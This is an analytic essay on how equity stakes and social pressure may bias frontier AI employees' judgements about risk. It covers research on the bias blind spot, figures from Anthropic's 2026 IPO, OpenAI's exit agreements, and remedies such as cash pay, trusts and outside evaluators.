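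If this objection is right, the surveys exaggerate how badly people misjudge themselves. The objection is much weaker against the valuation experiment, because the researchers had measured the bias that the agents failed to notice.

The third explanation was that people who claim to be less biased than others really are less biased. Mandel and colleagues describe a 2012 study by West and colleagues in which people who scored higher on measures of intelligence and reflective thinking had larger blind spots. The size of their blind spots was generally unrelated to how they did on tests of bias. A later study did not find the link with intelligence, and both studies relied on self-reported test scores. So the engineer's confidence that she is less biased than her colleagues is little evidence that she is.

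### A justification that most people reject

In *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), Sah and Loewenstein tested whether a sense of hardship makes doctors more willing to accept gifts from drug companies. They randomly assigned 301 American medical residents to three versions of a survey. In the control group, who answered the questions about gifts first, 21.7 per cent found gifts acceptable. Among residents who first answered questions about the sacrifices of their training, such as lost sleep, long hours, low pay and debt, 47.5 per cent did. The third group also read a suggestion that stagnant salaries and rising debt might justify gifts, and 60.3 per cent found them acceptable.

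Most residents rejected this justification when asked directly. Yet the reminders and the suggestion seemed to have more effect on them than on residents who accepted it, because those who accepted it already viewed gifts favorably and had less room to change. The third group also saw the suggestion at a different point in the survey, and more of them agreed with it, so the residents who rejected it may have differed between groups.

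Even residents' sense of hardship was easy to alter. Some reported their salary using a list whose lowest option covered everything up to $100,000, which made their pay look low. Half of them then rated their working conditions as okay or worse, compared with 37 per cent of those whose lowest option stopped at $20,000.

The three percentages are stated intentions, since nobody offered these residents a gift. The experiment shows that opinions about gifts can shift after a reminder that has no bearing on whether gifts distort prescribing. It can't show directly that the residents were unaware of this influence, because Sah and Loewenstein did not ask whether the earlier questions had affected their answers. The engineer may have spent years on a poorly paid doctorate. If she responds as the residents did, remembering it could make her shares feel deserved and her job easier to defend, even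 though it doesn't make her company's work any safer.

### Feeling more moral than the average person

Most people think they are more moral than average, and for some of them this is true. In *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, Tappin and McKay (2016) tried to measure how much of this belief is reasonable. They had 270 online participants rate themselves and the average person on 30 traits, and rate how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality, such as honest and manipulative, ten concerned ability and drive, and ten concerned sociability.

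Some difference between the two sets of ratings is reasonable. A person knows a lot about herself and little about strangers, so she should be cautious and rate the average person closer to the middle of the scale. She needs less caution if most people describe themselves in much the same way, because her self-description is then a good guide to the average person's, and her two ratings should be close.

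For each extra point of desirability in a moral trait, people rated themselves 0.76 points higher but rated the average person only 0.21 points higher. People's moral self-ratings were similar. When someone rated herself one point higher on one moral trait than on another, the group's average self-rating was typically 0.85 points higher too. Someone who used herself as a guide to others would therefore expect their ratings to rise with desirability 0.85 times as steeply as her own. Since ratings of the average person rose by 0.21 points, self-ratings should have risen by 0.21/0.85, or about 0.25. Caution about strangers can explain the difference between 0.21 and 0.25. Tappin and McKay call the rest of the gap, from 0.25 to 0.76, irrational.

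| Traits | Slope for the average person | Reasonable slope for oneself | Actual slope for oneself | People whose own slope was too steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 90% |
| Ability and drive | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Sociability | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 50% |

In the last column, the 90 per cent for morality is best compared with the 50 per cent for sociability, not with zero. People did not inflate their sociability ratings on average, yet half still came out as too steep, because some will fall on each side of any average.

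The method also assumes that other people's descriptions of themselves are about as trustworthy as one's own. If nearly everyone exaggerates their own honesty, the low ratings of the average person could be the accurate ones. It may also be sensible to assume the worst of strangers, since trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person. But if someone believes her own account of her character and discounts everyone else's, she needs evidence about herself that others lack about themselves. The engineer may well be more honest than most people, but her sense that she is provides little evidence, because nearly everyone feels the same way.

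### Records that count for more than introspection

People are right about themselves in some respects. Besides the realistic ratings for sociability, Pronin describes experiments in which payment made no difference to students' own plans to give blood, though they assumed it would sway their peers. The students were too cynical about other people, which can also produce a gap between how people judge themselves and how they judge others. People can sometimes foresee a bias too, as did many of the advisers who asked to see the evidence before seeing their commission. Introspection is least useful for sincere bias, because the person has no intention to be biased that they could discover.

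A record of past judgements is useful evidence because other people can check it. Suppose the engineer has reviewed 30 sets of safety test results and recommended delaying a launch 12 times, each time against her financial interest. That is better evidence of fairness than a feeling of being fair, but it needs a comparison. If reviewers who held no shares and did not know which company had built the models would have recommended 13 delays on the same results, her judgement is close to theirs. If they would have recommended 22, she has favoured her company despite the 12 delays. With only 30 cases, a small bias would be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

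She would need a complete record of her recommendations, each written down when she made it, because from memory she might mainly recall the cases that make her look good. The advice should also have gone against her own interests. Asking for one more day of testing hardly affects the value of her shares, and it may earn her a useful reputation for independence.

Even a good record supports only judgements of a similar kind. The engineer could be scrupulous about test results and still misjudge whether the company should exist. Her record on whether to keep her job consists of repeated decisions to stay, which a biased person and an unbiased person with good reasons would both have made. If she had once left a well-paid job on principle and written down her reasons at the time, that would be better evidence, although it would be a single case and would probably have involved less money than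 her current job.

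## How much frontier AI employees stand to gain, and on what terms

Outsiders can now estimate how much employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have at stake. The company had to publish figures on its employees' equity before it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Much less is public about the other frontier developers.

### From a grant to money in the bank

A company that pays in equity grants a new employee either options, which let her buy shares later at a fixed exercise price, or restricted stock units, which are shares it will give her later at no charge. Both typically vest over about four years, and she usually loses whatever hasn't vested if she leaves. A restricted stock unit is worth the full share price, while an option is worth the share price minus the exercise price.

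Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, so companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to a fifth of the shares of anyone with at least two years' service, up to $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. It paid the price from its March 2025 funding round, which Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* puts at $5.61 a share, adjusted for a later stock split. An employee who sold the full $2 million, perhaps to have less riding on Anthropic's success, gave up about 356,000 shares that were worth nearly $30 million when the company listed.

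After a company lists its shares, they have a daily price and anyone can buy them. Insiders usually have to sign an agreement, called a lock-up, not to sell for the first three to six months, so that they don't flood the market.

### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports an estimate that its 5,300 employees held shares worth $232 billion at that price, an average of about $44 million each. The table combines the earlier prices from Protos with later ones from *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) and *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026).

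| Date | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private funding round | $5.61 |
| September 2025 | Private funding round | $14.10 |
| February 2026 | Private funding round | $25.91 |
| May 2026 | Private funding round | $58.90 |
| November 2026 | Sale to the public | $83.00 |
| 19 November 2026 | First trade | $111.50 |
| 19 November 2026 | Close of first day | $97.17 |
| 24 November 2026 | Close | $81.91 |

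Employees who joined early gained the most. Someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have stock now worth about $66 million once it vests, according to Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Employees outside research gained too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes a May 2024 job advertisement for an assistant to manage executives' calendars and expenses, with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000 and equity as "a major component of the total compensation".

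The price then fell by 16 per cent in the three trading days after the first day's close. Employees held roughly 2.9 billion options and other awards, so they lost about $44 billion on paper, or $8 million per employee. The fall coincided with a wider drop in technology stocks. A researcher who had surveyed employees about AI risk before and after the fall could have tested whether their financial stake affected their beliefs.

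### Whether the average includes the founders

Fore puts the stakes of Anthropic's seven founders at about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. If the $232 billion included those stakes, the other employees would hold about $93 billion, an average of about $18 million each instead of $44 million.

The average of more than $50 million per employee almost certainly excludes the founders. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO* states this, and the company's own figures support it. According to Cameron, employees held about 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91), or $144 billion, and the other awards about $91 billion. The total of $235 billion is close to the press estimate, so that estimate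 seems to count employees' awards but not the 230 to 250 million shares that each founder owns.

Estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private shares, also fit the higher average. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* reports Hill's estimate that about 5,100 employees held more than $1 million each, 2,800 of them more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. Even if each held only the minimum for their group, together they would hold about $84 billion. That is nearly all of the $93 billion that would be left for employees other than the founders if the total included the founders' shares. Hill's model may rely on the same filing, so this is not a fully independent check.

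The $44 million average is still a poor guide to what a typical employee has. If Hill is right, the 600 richest hold at least a quarter of the total, while an employee in the middle has more than $10 million but perhaps not much more. At the end of September, employees' options had gained $119 billion on paper, but only $73 billion of that had vested. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees would each have at least $1 million in vested equity before tax, assuming a somewhat lower company value. The average may be too high for current staff if some awards belong to people who have left. But the total also seems to omit shares that employees had already bought with their options, which would make the average too low. Reuters could not verify either firm's estimates, and Anthropic's filing did not say what individual employees would receive.

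### When employees can sell

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first trading day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists further release dates for insiders' shares, many tied to later results.

After those first two opportunities, most employees can sell only through a plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. American regulators require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Other large technology companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives, but Anthropic wants to discuss sensitive information with its staff without tempting them to trade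 on it. An employee who saw an alarming safety test result could not sell her shares the next morning. But a sale she had arranged two months earlier might be due that week, and she would get more for her shares if the result stayed secret until the sale.

The founders are subject to different limits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of shares the day after the debut, about 1.4 per cent of what each of them owned.

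The founders also have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. But a separate trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, can elect a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This is partly the old remedy of finding a judge without a stake, though it applies to the company's decisions, not to what employees privately conclude about their work.

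### Pledges and matched donations

Anthropic matches shares that its employees give to charity. Employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one they give. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each. If an early employee had $10 million in vested shares and gave away half, charities would receive $20 million.

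Anthropic employees may have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company's matching gifts could come to about $53 billion, according to a TechCrunch estimate reported in UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. These sums depend on the share price and on employees keeping their pledges. The gifts made so far are smaller. Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August 2026.

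Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a commitment that is voluntary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. At the listing price, the pledge totals about $111 billion, and each founder would still keep about $4 billion.

### A question for job candidates

In August 2026, Anthropic was reportedly asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) cites Axios for this and adds that Dario Amodei had reportedly worried about keeping employees committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on an anonymous website that they had admitted they wouldn't be happy if the stock fell like that.

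The question may put off some people who care mainly about money, or at least make candidates think about the possibility before they own any shares. But it is a weak test of how they would behave later. Candidates who want the job can easily guess which answer the interviewer wants, and it is easy to agree to give up shares they don't yet have. Even a sincere answer may not last, since they haven't yet spent years watching a grant grow in value.

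### OpenAI's pay and exit agreements

OpenAI is also preparing to list its shares. By August 2026 it had filed confidentially and was considering a listing in 2027, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meanwhile, its employees have sold shares through tender offers. In October 2025, current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. In December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. This one-year figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's $44 million, which is the total that employees had built up over several years, after the share price had risen almost fifteenfold in 20 months.

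OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024. Those who refused could lose their vested equity. The company's documents also let it exclude former employees from tender offers, which could leave them with shares they had no practical way to sell. Employees normally regard vested equity as their own, so OpenAI was in effect threatening to take back pay they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise it.

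Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI governance researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, expecting this to cost him about $1.7 million, which he said was roughly 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise the company, which he later did. He acted against his own financial interest, although his equity was worth only about a twenty-sixth of the average at Anthropic.

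Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in response that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that company documents containing such terms bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released them from the promise not to criticise the company unless the company had made the same promise in return. Kokotajlo could therefore keep the equity he had been willing to give up.

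The threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. Former employees who signed could not have known that the company would back down, and nobody knows how many would have spoken publicly without the threat.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Researchers at Google DeepMind receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and those at Meta receive Meta shares. Both companies are public, so employees can usually sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. Both make most of their money from advertising, so if either paused its most advanced AI work, its share price would probably fall by less than Anthropic's would if it did the same, though investors in both now expect a lot from AI.

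Individual grants at these companies can still be very large. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. Meta was competing for a few well-known people when it made this exceptional offer, and most of its AI staff will have received far less.

xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) notes, so the value of its employees' equity depends on rockets and satellites as well as AI. SpaceX listed in June 2026 at a value of about $1.77 trillion. Its listing reportedly created about 4,400 millionaires in a workforce of roughly 22,000, or one in five, compared with Hill's estimate of 96 per cent at Anthropic. The SpaceX figure also covers welders and rocket engineers, so it gives little idea of what an AI researcher at xAI owns.

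### What a pause could cost one employee

Suppose the engineer has $10 million in shares, and her company pauses training new models because it can't show that they are safe. If the pause lowered the share price by 30 per cent, she would lose $3 million. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how investors would react. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, so this loss would be between seven and nine years' salary before tax.

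If she had already sold 45 per cent of her shares, as Anthropic's first two windows allow, the same fall would cost her $1.65 million, or four to five years' salary. Options can lose value faster than shares. If the share price fell from $83 to $58.10, an option with an exercise price of $50 would lose about three-quarters of its value. She would lose nothing if the price recovered before she sold.

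A donation pledge changes who would bear the loss. If she had promised half of her $10 million under the three-for-one match, the fall would cost her $1.5 million and her chosen charities $6 million. Her own stake would be smaller, but the total that depended on the share price would rise from $10 million to $25 million. If she cared about those charities as much as her own wealth, she would have more reason to hope the company didn't pause.

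A pause would cost her $3 million, but she would probably have little control over whether it happened. If arguing for a pause raised its chance by one in a thousand, she would lose an average of $3,000, or about two days' pay, not counting any harm to her career. On these figures, her shares would give her a strong reason to hope that a pause was unnecessary, but only a weak financial reason to keep quiet if she thought it was needed.

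## The dispute over holding equity while judging a company's risks

Someone whose job is to decide whether a model is safe risks more money by arguing for a pause than an ordinary engineer, who risks little because she would hardly change the odds. Suppose a person in that job owns $10 million in shares and a pause would lower their price by 30 per cent. If her report raised the chance of a pause by ten percentage points, her expected loss would be $300,000, or most of a year's base salary. AI employees and their critics have argued in public about whether people in such jobs should own shares in their employer.

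### A question for a new employee

In late 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the written specification for its behaviour. In a public post announcing the move, he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy humanity's future at 10 per cent or more. He wrote that he would try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged that his incentives might still be distorted.

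A critic asked him why he was comfortable taking equity. The critic thought that anyone evaluating Claude's character should first make sure they wouldn't lose a huge sum by finding further training or release unsafe. The critic had made the general case in 2024, in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*. Nearly all AI company staff, including those who decide whether new models are safe to build and release, receive much of their pay in equity. That equity would probably lose value if their employer stopped building or releasing models, so the people responsible for raising the alarm could lose a lot of money by doing so.

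Another participant suggested that if owning shares could sway someone's judgement, that person was wrong for the job anyway. The critic replied that AI risk is so hard to measure that it will seldom be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise under such uncertainty. Butler and Konow both expected ambiguity to have this effect.

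The experiments support the critic's worry more than his remedy of cash pay. The forensic experts, whose work is closest to a risk evaluator's, tended to favour the side they thought had hired them, and an evaluator paid in cash still knows who hired her. The study of companies that misreported their accounts is better evidence for cash pay, because the companies where no employee spoke up had granted more stock options. If the options caused the silence, and would do the same at AI companies, cash pay would do more to get evaluators to speak up than to correct what they believe.

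### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He distinguished an employee whose shares bias her beliefs from one who sees the facts correctly but whose interests differ from the world's. He wrote that both problems affect all kinds of staff, and leaders most of all, since they have the most equity and the most influence. He thought that refusing equity would do much to solve them, and would also let outsiders see that this particular conflict was gone.

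He still planned to accept the shares for now, partly because of how much he could donate. He also wanted security, the freedom to choose later jobs and fund his own projects, and money to help his family and perhaps raise children. He acknowledged that some of these reasons were not altruistic. He said he would keep thinking about it, discuss it with colleagues and friends, and give up the equity if his role or his understanding of the drawbacks changed.

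This is a reasonable position for someone who expects to give a lot away. The donations would do good whether or not he ever faced a decision that his shares could distort. He also hadn't convinced himself that the money was only for charity, as a self-deceiver might.

The plan to reconsider later is the weak part, because giving up equity becomes harder as its value grows. Shares worth $1 million at Anthropic's September 2025 price were worth about $5.9 million at the listing. In Batson's unpublished experiment, fewer people let the experimenter flip the coin for them when they had more to lose. We can't infer from an experiment with mild electric shocks how a philosopher would treat several million dollars, but the result is a reason to set the conditions early. An employee could write down which events would make her give up her shares and ask someone who owns none to judge whether they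 had happened.

Carlsmith had published his main views on AI before he joined, so he has a good record to compare his later views with. He planned to stay in touch with people who saw things differently. He declined to promise that his views would not move towards those of his new colleagues, since he might learn from them.

### An employee who notices no effect

Another Anthropic employee said that his equity barely affected his decisions, and that the good the money could do justified the conflict of interest. He had already made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, a decision he found easy. When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice his shares influencing him. If money drove his decisions, he said, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.

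Someone objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The survey of medical residents supports this, since far more of them thought drug promotion didn't affect them than thought it didn't affect other doctors. AI employees probably have similarly poor self-knowledge, because researchers also found it among students and among agents valuing a company. But the size of the influence on doctors doesn't generalize to AI employees, because a pen or a lunch is trivial compared with millions of dollars, and drug companies give gifts to promote their products, whereas AI companies use shares mainly to hire and keep staff.

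The employee told readers that they didn't need to rely on his word. His point about taxes is better evidence than his introspection because it concerns what he does. It suggests that he isn't preoccupied with money, but a person can be biased without being greedy, as the agents on a flat fee were. His arguments for costly measures would be stronger evidence if someone had recorded how often he made them and how often a colleague without shares would have done so in his place.

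### Colleagues, friends and status

The same employee thought that his social surroundings distorted his views far more than his equity did. He mentioned his secure, high-status job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the attraction of having inside knowledge. He guessed that whether someone lives in Berkeley or San Francisco affects their outlook on these questions at least ten times as much as equity does.

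Several experiments suggest he could be right about the direction. Debaters began to believe their side's case after 15 minutes of preparation. Agents on a flat fee still privately valued a company in their client's favour. But these studies measured the effect of taking a side for about an hour, with very little money involved. Nobody has compared the effect of years of friendship with that of a life-changing sum, so the factor of ten is only a guess.

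One participant accepted that colleagues might be a bigger source of bias than equity, but concluded that employees should still refuse the equity and also make an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them. This seems right, because having a larger source of bias is no reason to keep a smaller one unless removing it would be too great a sacrifice, and shares are easier to give up than friends.

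The influence of money is hard to separate from the influence of friendship. Most of the colleagues who tell the engineer over lunch that the company is careful also own shares, and selling her own would not change what she hears from them.

### Giving the shares to charity

*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. An employee who makes a binding pledge can no longer hope to keep the pledged shares, but she still has reason to want the gift to be large. Canelakes reports that the company's charitable fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts would together be worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $136 billion at $83. A $12 fall in the share price would therefore cost charities about $20 billion.

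The fund gives donors a further reason to hope for a high share price. It holds 846.8 million shares, or 5 per cent of the company, and Anthropic's board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a baseline, reportedly the $83 listing price. At $83 the fund is worth about $70 billion. If the price rose 50 per cent to $124.50 and the board added the extra shares, the fund would have about $148 billion for good causes, more than double the original amount.

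The employee who had pledged half his shares recognised this problem, but thought his pledge added almost nothing to it, because colleagues would be giving far more to causes he also supports. The figures support this. If he pledged $5 million in shares and Anthropic added $15 million, the total would be less than 0.03 per cent of the $76 billion in pledges and matching gifts that Canelakes reports. If he cares about what all that money could do, he would want the share price to rise even if he owned no shares. His argument doesn't cover the half he has not pledged, although he expects to donate most of that too.

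People outside the company can also have this conflict. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* describes nonprofits preparing for donations from newly rich employees. Someone who works for one of these nonprofits may own no AI shares and still have reason to hope that Anthropic does well.

A pledge would reduce the conflict most if the donor couldn't take it back and the charity sold the shares quickly, because the gift's value would then no longer depend on the company. Many Anthropic employees, however, cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. The founders could withdraw their larger pledge, which the company's prospectus calls a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

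Charity might even make some biases harder to resist. An employee who notices that she hopes to get rich may become suspicious of her reasons for staying. If she hopes to pay for malaria treatment, she has less reason to be suspicious and another respectable argument for wanting the company to succeed. In Konow's model, both would make it easier for her to distort her beliefs. No experiment has tested this on people who have pledged shares.

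### Admitting the conflict and acting against it

Carlsmith disclosed his conflict to thousands of strangers in his post, so the experiments on disclosure apply to him better than they would to a diary entry. They give little reason to think that admitting the conflict made him more biased. He had chosen his job. In the later dot experiments, the advisers had also chosen their conflict, and disclosure didn't clearly increase their exaggeration. He also said that Anthropic might help cause human extinction, which doesn't exaggerate the company's merits. The one visible benefit of the admission was that it gave the critic something specific to question, and Carlsmith said that the question made him think more seriously about his equity. But he kept the same financial interest, and his readers still couldn't tell how far to discount what he said.

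One participant argued that employees who own shares are more credible when they warn of danger, because they are speaking against their own interest. Another doubted that this would persuade the public. Many people believe that AI companies talk about extinction because it is good for business, so they may see a warning as advertising. The argument could work better inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that everyone in the room, herself included, would lose money by doing the right thing.

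Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 avoids some of this ambiguity. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months because he was worried about AI safety. Staff have to stay six months before any equity vests, so he gave up all of his. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in his previous employer, OpenAI, which could benefit if customers or investors left Anthropic. But he was warning about the whole industry, and a general loss of confidence would hurt OpenAI too.

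Giving up the money is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right. Sincere people can lose a lot of money by acting on a mistaken belief, as the mortgage traders did when they bought houses. The sacrifice also gives him a reason to keep believing it was necessary.

### What critics stand to gain

Critics of AI companies have conflicts of interest too. A safety nonprofit may depend on donors who think the danger is grave, and a researcher known for predicting disaster would lose some of her reputation if the danger turned out to be small. If most of her friends are worried about AI, she may find it awkward to announce a reassuring conclusion. Her salary is probably far smaller than an Anthropic employee's equity, but the experiments in which people with no stake took on their side's views suggest she could be biased anyway.

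The participant who wanted employees to plan for social pressure said the advice applied to AI pessimists too, but he thought it reasonable to ask more of people whose product might destroy the world. He is right that employees have more responsibility, since an overconfident employee could do more damage than an overconfident critic, but that doesn't make the critic's estimate of the risk more accurate.

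While some critics' interests favour pessimism, a nonprofit that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff has a reason to be polite about the company. No study has measured how much these interests affect what critics say, so an outsider can do little more than ask critics the same questions she would ask the engineer, such as whether they have ever published a conclusion that their supporters disliked.

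### Cash pay, selling shares and recusal

Each of the remedies in the table deals with only part of what equity can do.

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it costs or leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Cash pay for safety staff | Their financial reasons to believe the company is safe or to keep quiet | More cash, and a growing pay gap if the shares rise; leaders still own shares |
| Selling the shares | The same reasons, from the date of the sale | Lost gains and possibly tax; opinions formed earlier may remain |
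| Recusal | The influence of one person's bias on a decision | Her expertise; her replacement may own shares too |
| Trustees without equity | Shareholders' power over the board | Less inside knowledge, and investors lose some control |
| Outside evaluators | Reliance on insiders' judgement, and staff silence | Risk to trade secrets, and disputes about access and publication |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November listing, so it could easily afford to pay its risk evaluators in cash instead of equity, despite the common objection that companies can't. One participant in the 2024 discussion estimated that large AI companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. On that estimate, replacing the equity of 1,000 people with cash would cost nearly $600 million a year. The proposal covers only those who evaluate risk, and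 for 100 people it would cost under $60 million a year.

Fair pay is a harder problem. Carlsmith worried that if safety jobs paid less than others, they would attract fewer researchers who care about both safety and money. Paying some employees cash equal to the initial value of their colleagues' shares would not keep their pay equal. Someone who received $570,000 in Anthropic shares at the March 2025 price would have had $8.4 million at the listing price, while a colleague paid in cash would have had $570,000 plus any investment returns. The company would also have to decide who counts as a risk evaluator, and people might hesitate to move into or out of those roles.

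Paying evaluators in cash rather than equity would not change the financial incentives of the people who read their reports and decide what to do. If a pause cut the share price by 30 per cent, each Anthropic founder's stake would fall by about $6 billion.

An employee who sells her shares no longer loses money when she reports a danger, but she may keep the opinions she formed while she owned them. The students in Bonn were still biased after they finished arguing their side. She may also own other companies' shares that would fall with the industry, as Carlsmith did. Recusal works best when someone without a stake can take over, and in a company where nearly everyone owns shares, that person usually has to come from outside.

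### Trustees and outside evaluators

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's board and remove the directors it elects, but it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO*. This power over the board could help if shareholders wanted to release a model that the directors thought unsafe. But it doesn't change what employees believe, and the directors depend on employees to tell them about the risks.

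The trust's majority was less secure in practice shortly before the listing. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant, and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties. He would therefore have decided any vote that set the trust's three directors against the other three. The trust's governing agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how shareholders might dissolve it. A trustee who owns no shares may also still care about a charity that hopes for Anthropic money.

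In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess. METR can publish its findings on risk without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits.

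Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports, though the company admits the parallel is imperfect. Unlike the banks, Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. An organisation that wants to keep its access, or work for other AI companies, may have a reason to be lenient even if its staff own no shares. METR has also accepted free computing credits from AI companies in the past, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

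Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

METR's earlier reviews suggest that outsiders chosen by a company can still disagree with it. In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two of its models was low. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report then argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. This criticism of the argument doesn't show that the risk was high or that equity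 had swayed Anthropic's staff. But an employee who had accepted the report's conclusion could now compare her view with an outsider's.

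## How much influence insiders have and how much they think they have

Many AI employees who fear the technology say they can do more good inside a company than outside it. Nobody checks an employee's beliefs about her own influence the way outside evaluators can check a company's claims about its models. If she overestimates her influence, her job will look more justified than it is.

### Claims that add up to more than 100 per cent

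Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution*, studied how group members divide responsibility for what they did together. In one experiment, 37 married couples judged who was responsible for activities such as making breakfast, shopping and taking important decisions. Husband and wife separately marked a point on a line between "primarily wife" and "primarily husband", and the shares they claimed usually added up to more than the whole. The researchers had asked for percentages in a pilot test, but the spouses remembered their figures, compared them afterwards and quarrelled.

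The couples also claimed too much responsibility for some bad things, such as causing arguments, which a wish to look good can't easily explain. Ross and Sicoly attributed this to people recalling their own contributions more easily than anyone else's. They found the same pattern in student discussion groups and among 158 college basketball players.

Schroeder, Caruso and Epley, in *Many hands make overlooked work*, predicted that over-claiming would grow with the size of the group, because each member overlooks the work of more people. In a simple model with invented numbers, everyone does an equal amount, and each person counts all her own work but only two-thirds of each colleague's. In a team of two, each claims 1/(1 + ⅔), or 60 per cent, and the claims add up to 120 per cent. In a team of eight, each claims 17.6 per cent instead of 12.5, and the total is 141 per cent. In a company of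 5,000, the total is almost 150 per cent, so each employee overrates her share by almost half.

The totals in real teams can be similar. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* reports that students' claims added up to more than 140 per cent in some teams of eight or more. Schroeder's group found that over-claiming on academic papers increased with the number of authors, and The Doctor Will See You Now quotes her as saying that people "think their reporting is accurate". A total above 100 per cent means that somebody claimed too much, but it doesn't show who, since the member with the largest claim may have done most of the work.

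People over-claimed less when they first estimated what the others had done, or even just listed the others' names, according to Chicago Booth Review. This suggests that much over-claiming comes from what people have in mind rather than what they want. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later working paper with a similar explanation, that people know their own effort better than everyone else's. The engineer could therefore overrate her influence even if she had nothing to gain.

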